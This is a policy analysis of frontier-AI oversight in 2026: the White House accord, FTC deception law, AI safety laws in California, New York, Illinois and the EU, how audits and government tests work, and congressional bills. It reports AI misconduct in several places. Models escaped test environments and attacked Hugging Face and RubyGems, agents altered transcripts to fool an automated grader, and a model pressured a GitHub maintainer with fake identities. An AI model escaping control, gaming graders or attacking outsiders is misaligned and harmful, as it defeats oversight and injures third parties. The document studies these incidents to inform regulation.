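The accord itself had no dates. By mid-October the task force had adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and on December 3 its members met the signatories to set some. CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) both quote the White House's statement on the meeting. (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its quotation is the fuller one on technical controls.)

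| Clause | What is due | Date | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | A "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | The roadmap, which the companies agreed to announce |
| Internal controls | "Minimum internal standards" | January 31, 2027 | Nothing, unless a company publishes them |
| Internal team | The team exists | December 31, 2026 | A company's announcement |
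| External auditor | The company has hired one | December 31, 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| Board committee | A meeting to review compliance, which companies "will aim to" hold | January 31, 2027 | Nothing, unless a company reports it |

The six companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works and perhaps to help it write better standards, though it would later have to judge any standards it helped write. The statement also describes the job more broadly than the accord does. It says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which might include testing the models, while checking controls might involve only reading procedures and logs.

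The December meeting mainly settled one of the five questions, the one about dates. It is still unclear what the companies must do, because the signatories haven't published a definition of "robust" or the content of the minimum standards. On consequences, Trump has suggested only that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", AP reports.

The accord also covers only those who signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, nor did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

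### When breaking a pledge becomes deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's policy since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably about something that would affect the customer's decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

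Suppose a developer's website says that an outside auditor has checked the controls on every model it sells, but the auditor never saw two of them. A hospital buys a model partly because of that claim. Although no law required the audit, the FTC can respond to the false statement by demanding the company's records and seeking an order against further false claims. If the company breaks the order, the agency can ask a court for a fine of more than $50,000 per violation.

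In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an FTC order. In 2019, eight years after the first accusation, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated that order.

According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord says the four steps will give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". That wording would help an FTC lawyer, because a company that signed it would find it harder to argue that it had made a private promise to the president that no customer was supposed to rely on.

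Still, the law on deception covers only some of the ways a pledge can fail. A developer that makes no promises deceives nobody by failing to act. One that truthfully announces weak controls is also safe, because the FTC would be judging its honesty, not the controls. A company could defend almost any system as "robust", and it breaks a promise that it "will aim to" do something only if it never tries. A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pause, and the agency would have little to object to as long as the company's later statements were true.

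Each of these limits gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend saying less. If precise promises create far more legal risk than vague ones, enforcement could make future pledges vaguer. Customers can counter this by asking for exact terms in their contracts, which a large bank or a government department could probably get.

The FTC also acts after the fact and chooses its cases. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of the technology, and Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC. Still, the FTC is investigating several AI companies. A foreign government can't make the FTC open a case, and usually can't read its files during an investigation.

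People harmed by a model may have other remedies. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer-fraud law, Duball reports. Such a case doesn't depend on a pledge, and if it succeeds, it could give every developer a reason to be careful, including those that signed nothing. But it would be slow, and someone has to be harmed first.

### Who chooses the standard

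The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the accord captures most of the benefits of light regulation. Companies can change their controls as models change, without waiting for a legislature. They can choose their own auditors, so no government licensing office can delay them. An audit may find a flaw before it hurts anyone, and if something goes wrong, a court can use the records to distinguish recklessness from an accident. Cato also thinks the FTC could punish companies that break their promises.

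This argument is strong while nobody knows which controls are best. If Congress had written detailed rules in 2023, it would probably have said little about swarms of agents that exchange messages during a test. The six companies may also learn more by trying different controls than by all following one manual, especially since they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

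A developer that chooses its own standard and auditor can get a clean report by writing an easy standard and hiring a lenient auditor. Even an honest auditor knows that the client can hire someone else next year. A large auditor may feel less pressure to please the client. Anthropic's contract with Accenture, for example, is worth less than 1% of Accenture's yearly revenue. A small laboratory with one or two such customers would have much more to lose by upsetting one, though it might understand the models better.

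Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. Her objection, which she gave AP in December, is that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If she is right, an auditor who depends on the company for access will have more trouble each year.

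The Cato Institute asks who decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, and what happens if a new developer reaches the frontier without having signed the accord. Smaller companies had no say in rules that courts might one day treat as the industry's standard of care. Because the accord sets no limits on the government, the Cato Institute also fears that officials could punish a company with little justification, for instance by using export controls to keep its models off the market. Leaving penalties unspecified therefore doesn't necessarily make regulation light, since a company can't plan for punishment by an angry official the way it can plan for a $10 million fine for missing an audit.

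One addition would answer some of these objections without a licensing office or a common standard. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, for example six months after making a pledge, what they did about each part of it. An invented version for the accord might say:

> By January 31, 2027, and every six months after that, each company will publish its minimum standards, its external auditor's name and fee, and a list of the models and controls the auditor examined. It will also state how many serious problems the auditor found and how many the company has fixed. The auditor will sign the statement or publish its reasons for refusing.

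This would require a company to write a few pages twice a year. The pages would give the number of problems but not describe them, so that attackers don't learn where the unfixed ones are. A reader in Beijing could see that one company's auditor had examined twelve models and another's only one. The FTC could also compare these specific statements with each company's records.

A company could still choose an easy standard, but it would have to do so in public. It could also refuse to publish the statement, though other governments would at least know it had refused. The larger weakness is that Microsoft, Amazon and any future competitor could ignore the arrangement because they never signed it.

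## Disclosure and audit laws

A law can cover Microsoft, Amazon and companies that don't exist yet, whether or not they would sign a pledge. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have such a law for frontier AI. Developers remain mostly free to decide how to build their models, but they must document how they manage the risks, publish some of this and report certain accidents to officials. Illinois will also require outside audits.

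California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first such American law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. So California trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, lets officials check the claims, and can use what it learns to write better rules later.

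Some advocates of light regulation accept compulsory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, endorses it as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

For verification, the most useful part of SB 53 is probably the penalty for a large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation* (2026). The company writes its own promises, but California can enforce them once they are published under the law. A developer can drop a promise, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it has to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. It could also put its boldest promises in a blog post instead of the framework.

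SB 53 also bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns and requires employers to give them an anonymous way to do so. This form of verification takes little effort, because an engineer may already know what an inspector would take months to find.

### Four laws side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
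|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Almost the same developers as in California | Modelled on California, with the same revenue limit | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and others that the European Commission designates |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | The same | The same, plus redacted audit reports | A summary of the training data |
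| What do officials receive, among other things? | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and details of who owns the company | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and audit reports | Incident reports, and technical documents on request |
| How soon must they report an incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
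| Is there an outside audit? | No | No | Every year | No yearly audit, but outside experts must test very capable models |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fines, with a separate amount for later violations | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |
| When does it apply? | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

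Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are partly right. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer could follow the strictest rule everywhere by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring one auditor a year. The laws might still diverge, because New York has created an office that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

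The EU imposes heavier duties. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must evaluate it, including by simulating attacks and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from hackers, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that helps companies show they meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law.

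The largest difference is in the fines. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the EU's limits. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the 3% limit is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. California's $1 million fine is less than 11 minutes' revenue. If the company could make an extra $20 million by skipping a test and launching a week early, California's fine wouldn't deter it even if officials were certain to find out, because L would be smaller than G in the compliance condition. However, a prosecutor could allege several violations, and the company might also lose customers or a lawsuit.

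### Which developers the laws cover

California and the EU both use training computation to pick out the most capable models. A common estimate of the computation in a training run, in FLOP, is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. With a trillion parameters it would take about 1.2 × 10^26 and be above both.

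With a fixed compute threshold, a company knows before training whether the law will apply, and officials don't have to test the model to find out. But better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 6 × 10^25 next year, below California's threshold, and 7.5 × 10^24 in four years, below the EU's. It would be just as good at helping someone make a biological weapon. Legislators could lower the threshold each year, but the law would then apply to more companies, including smaller ones, and would no longer be narrow.

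Developers now improve models after the main training run through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. California's definition counts this computation. A model can also do better by reasoning for longer each time someone uses it, but the definition doesn't count that computation because it isn't training. A model just under the threshold that works on a problem for ten hours could outperform a larger one that answers in a minute.

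The EU partly corrects for the imprecision of its compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. These exceptions make the law more accurate but less suitable as an international commitment, because another government can check a compute figure more easily than the Commission's judgment.

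In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computation a developer used.

Revenue is easier to check because companies already account for it. The $500 million limit in the state laws includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), so a rich company can't avoid the law by training models in a small subsidiary. Most start-ups and universities fall below the limit, but so does any well-funded newcomer at the frontier that has no customers yet. California still requires developers below the limit to publish basic information about a new frontier model and report serious incidents, but not to have a safety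 framework.

### How an audit works

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. The first audits under it are still more than a year away, so here is an invented one. A developer called Larkspur has published this framework:

> Before we release any model, we will run 200 hacking tasks on it. If it completes more than 60, we will not release it until our safety director has approved extra safeguards in writing. Our staff will review 5% of the sessions in which a released model operates a computer by itself.

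The auditor first decides which promises, models and months to examine. Larkspur offers a list of the three models it released that year. The auditor also asks about models that only employees use, because one of them may have reached the public under another name.

The auditor then needs access. It works in Larkspur's office, on Larkspur's computers, so that no secrets leave the building. It interviews staff and reads test logs, release approvals and records of which chips ran and when. The Illinois law includes rules on auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Without such rules, a company could choose which documents to hand over and refuse everything else.

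The auditor then compares the list of models with the chip records to see whether Larkspur left out a training run. It also repeats some of the hacking tasks and checks a sample of the session reviews. Suppose that 1% of these reviews never took place and an employee made up the records. If the auditor picks 50 records at random and can recognise a made-up one, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With 300 records, the chance rises to about 95%. Readers therefore need to know the sample size to judge how much a clean report proves.

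In this case the auditor finds a breach. Larkspur ran the 200 tasks on its third model on March 12, and the model completed 55. The company then trained the model for three more weeks and released it on April 9 without repeating the test. The released version completes 71 tasks when the auditor tests it, so Larkspur should have held it back until the safety director approved extra safeguards. Larkspur's website truthfully said that the company had tested the model for hacking, but nobody outside the company could have known that the test was done on an earlier version.

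Finally, Larkspur publishes the report. Under the Illinois law, it can redact sensitive parts, but it must send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must also keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. Redaction lets readers learn that one model in three broke the framework without revealing to hackers which tasks the model is good at.

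The auditor can establish whether Larkspur followed its framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. If Larkspur had set its limit at 150 tasks instead of 60, the same model would have passed. The auditor could offer an opinion on the right limit, but would need a standard from outside the company to call 150 a breach. A government that writes this standard takes on a harder job and shares the blame if the standard is wrong. Until such a standard exists, publishing the limits has some value, because a hospital choosing between two developers can compare them.

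### Choosing the auditor

A developer normally pays its own auditor, as it does under the White House accord, so the auditor has a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from advising the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and the accounts Andersen approved turned out to be false.

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on this problem. Under SB 813, a California agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations. An auditor may accept a normal fee from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also set procedures for suspending auditors, for example for conflicts of interest or false statements in their reports. The other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors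 with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated auditor. But they have some reason to do so, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to set its criteria. The Illinois audit duty begins the same day, so developers there may have to pick an auditor before California has designated any.

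Few people are qualified to audit AI developers, and they move between organizations. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and someone who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems. A rule against any past connection with the industry could leave very few qualified auditors.

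The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute has proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which would let readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The first resembles the outside testing that developers already pay for, in which testers have limited time and access. The fourth is continuous and should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors, so that states could rely on it in a treaty. Larkspur's audit would fall well short of the fourth level, because the auditor relied on chip records that Larkspur kept and could have falsified.

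### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It wrote to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, with questions about copyright, security or safety. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it evidence from people other than the developers' lawyers.

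A request for information is an early step and sets a deadline. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about the models that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what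 their own agents were doing.

According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A duty to report therefore works best when officials can also learn of unreported incidents from other sources, such as victims, whistleblowers and auditors.

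By late November the Commission had taken no public steps against the two companies beyond asking questions. The signatories of the open letter want it, if necessary, to run its own evaluations, impose fines and remove models from the market. Staffing may be an obstacle. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reports that the AI Office has about 125 employees, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the office needs far more support.

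California went to court sooner. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on November 16. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack foreseeable because, he said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The claims it describes are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which are much older legal ideas than frontier AI, so the case is not yet evidence that SB 53 works.

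The lawsuit could make companies' public accounts of accidents vaguer, just as the law on deception could make their pledges vaguer. A legal duty to report limits this problem, because staying silent is then risky too. Another solution comes from aviation, where American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential safety programme can usually avoid a penalty.

### Models that never leave the company

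The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and it is unclear whether the AI Act applied to them. Huijts thinks the Act generally doesn't cover such models, but the Commission told Soares that a developer's duties last from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, however, reports that a Commission official said the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

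On the official's reading, the EU couldn't punish a developer for a badly built sandbox until something escaped from it. The Commission's power to remove a model from the market would also achieve little against an unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions. A court may eventually have to answer them.

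The American state laws, though lighter in most ways, go further in this respect. Illinois will require large developers to send its emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California has a similar requirement.

The state laws have a gap in their definition of an incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists what developers must report in New York. The list includes loss of control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's definition is almost identical.

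The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The agents altered transcripts to trick the automated grader, but this happened during a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute what the test was designed to provoke. A 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer can reasonably conclude that nothing reportable happened. The legislatures could close this gap by also requiring developers to report when an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission.

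### What another government could rely on

| Record | Who can read it? | What could another government learn from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anyone | What the company has promised to do |
| Transparency report | Anyone | What the company claims about a model |
| Incident report | The officials who receive it | Nothing, unless they share it |
| Illinois audit report, from 2028 | Anyone, with redactions | Whether an outside auditor thinks the company followed its framework |
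| Answer to a Commission request | The AI Office | Nothing, unless the EU shares it |

An official in Beijing can already compare the published frameworks of American developers and see when one of them removes a promise. Transparency reports are weaker evidence because the company writes them, but California can punish a company for deceptive statements, so the reports deserve more trust than advertisements. The audit reports should be the best public records, provided the redactions don't hide the findings.

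But the US government hasn't promised any of this to anyone. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California can't offer its records to China as part of an agreement. Congress could also override the state laws, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking them. The federal government could make these records part of an international commitment with little effort, by promising to leave the state laws in place or by copying them into federal law.

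The EU can question OpenAI and Chinese developers under its own law, without such a promise, because they sell their models in Europe. China has much less power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models there. Even the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

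## Government testing and the power to block a release

A government that promises to keep dangerous models off the market needs to be able both to test a model and to block it. The US government had no AI law that let it forbid a release, so it used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes. Its orders kept Anthropic's Mythos from the EU's testers and also cut off paying customers. Britain has one of the world's best-known testing institutes, but the institute can't stop a release. China requires an assessment before launch but mostly checks for forbidden content.

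### How a test works

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from the audit example, plans to release a new model on June 1 and offers it to Britain's AI Security Institute on May 4. Larkspur chooses the date and the version. It gives the testers remote access and keeps the weights on its own machines. For some tests it switches off the safeguards, because the testers want to know what the model could do for someone who got around those safeguards.

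One test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. The institute runs the model ten times and gives Larkspur the results on May 29. Larkspur can then delay the release, add safeguards or ignore the results, and British officials can only try to persuade it.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports AISI's test results from May. A new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

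Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do a task, but ten failures are weak evidence that it can't. A model that succeeds one time in five has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of failing all ten, and a criminal can try more than ten times. The institute also set a limit of 2.5 million tokens on the tests it uses to compare models, and it thinks scores could rise with a higher limit. Results also go out of date quickly. The version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested in May did better than the one from a month earlier.

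Testing can cause harm. In July the institute asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to pressure the person who ran the project into accepting it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, according to Anthropic, the attack failed. When the company later restarted the model repeatedly from one point in the transcript, the model began the attack in 83% of those runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

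Testers who only counted completed tasks might have missed this behaviour, so the case is good evidence for letting outsiders watch a model work. But approved American organisations already had access to Mythos 5 by then, and the institute and Anthropic didn't publish their full analyses until October 23.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The British institute can test only what developers give it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before its September 1 launch but let similar American organisations test it.

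Only vetted American organisations could use the model at launch, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. The reason is unconfirmed, but Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another dispute with the US government, which had barred foreigners from the model's predecessor in June. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

The British government replied that only a week earlier its institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. So voluntary testing still gives Britain a lot of information. But Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and unusual skill in hacking and biology, so it is the kind of model a government would most want to test. Anthropic also built the publicly available Fable 5.1 on the same underlying model. If someone found a way around Fable's stricter safeguards, the institute would have no early test of its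 own of what the model could then do.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models by agreement with developers. It is part of the Commerce Department and was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, then changed its approach after Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

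Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a framework of standards, and the White House negotiated with developers over voluntary safety and security standards for new models. It had shown them a draft by late July, but the public hadn't seen one by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Officials have a reason for some secrecy, since a detailed list of tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, but foreign governments need to read the standards to judge them.

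### What China requires before launch

China restricts the release of public chatbots, although Americans who oppose rules on releasing models sometimes argue that it has no comparable restrictions. Their argument is closer to the truth for restrictions aimed at hacking and biological weapons.

Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes most chatbots. The law calls the procedure a filing, but the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can delay it, so it works much like a licence.

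The first technical standard for these assessments, from February 2024, requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

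A model that answers one forbidden question in twenty can therefore pass. This may be acceptable for insults, but not for instructions on culturing a pathogen. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that don't offer their models to the public in mainland China. Under these rules, a company in Hangzhou could train a model that is very good at breaking into banks' networks and run a thousand copies internally without filing anything.

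China restricts releases more than the United States does, but mainly for other reasons. Its procedure could still be useful for an agreement. If Xi promised to test models for hacking ability before release, his regulator could add that test to an assessment that companies already have to complete. Trump would need the developers' consent or a new law to do the same. American officials would still need to see the evidence, but outsiders now see little more than a list of services that have completed the filing.

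### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ITPro reports that the controls essentially banned foreign users. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even inside the United States, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to switch off a model for everyone.

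By June 30 the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic could release Fable 5 widely, but only a limited group of approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart say in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules.

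The criticism is mostly right. Developers had no published limit they could use to judge whether the government would suspend their next model. When Fable 5 came back, outsiders had no agreed test for checking whether it had become safer or Anthropic had simply negotiated well. Officials can also restore a restriction in private talks, just as they can lift one.

In the government's defence, it acted quickly on a model it thought was dangerous, and Congress had given it no better way to do so. Congress could still write a law that lets officials act in an emergency and requires them to publish their reasons afterwards.

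American regulation is light only on paper, because its most important limits are unwritten. No federal law requires a frontier developer to test anything, so the written rules are light in scope, stringency and checking. But for a Toronto bank that had built its customer service on Fable 5, a sudden suspension of the model would be about as heavy as regulation gets. In Norland, a company knows that it can release its model once it has published the test score. An American developer has less paperwork, but it can't plan for a suspension that might come at any time and last for weeks or months.

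The episode showed other governments that Washington can take a model off the market. That makes an American promise to stop a dangerous release more believable, but Beijing can't learn from the episode what Washington considers dangerous.

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House. The FRONTIER Act is Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a bill she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

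| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check? | A planned release | Planned use inside the company, or a planned release | Training a frontier model |
| Who does the checking? | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| What must the model or developer do? | Get approval before release | Meet safety standards set by the government | Follow rules on disclosure, reporting and audits, with no binding federal safety standard |
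| How could the government stop a model? | Refuse approval | The Commerce Secretary blocks the release | Block a model it finds dangerous |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it. If the regulator had only the power to block releases, a developer could release a model unless the regulator objected. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow. Suppose it can examine 10 models a year and developers submit 20. At the end of the year, the 10 unexamined models would still be waiting under licensing, but would already be released if the regulator had only the power to block. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about another testing proposal, whose effectiveness would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with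 every release.

Licensing has had some unexpected supporters. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have had to hand over code and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

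Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, would go much further and license the companies themselves. Under her framework, an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and no chartered company could own both AI systems and AI infrastructure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is not yet clear which businesses would need a charter.

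Of the three bills, only the SAFE draft would have government staff do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. Government testers would also be able to explain their results to another government more easily. But a government that both promotes and grades American AI also has a conflict of interest, and private assessors might pay better salaries.

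The SAFE draft also covers models that a developer uses internally, so it could have applied to the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it probably would not have applied to the models in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing.

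The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To limit improvement, CAISI would first have to decide how to measure it, and improvement is as hard to define as recursive self-improvement.

In their view, the draft's greatest weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would begin almost at once. The British institute estimated in May that models' performance on cyber tasks, by its measure, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, performance would improve about fourteenfold before most of the act applied. Regulators need time to hire staff and write standards, but they could start with a few tests and add more later.

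#### How sure the government must be

Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower power to block. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

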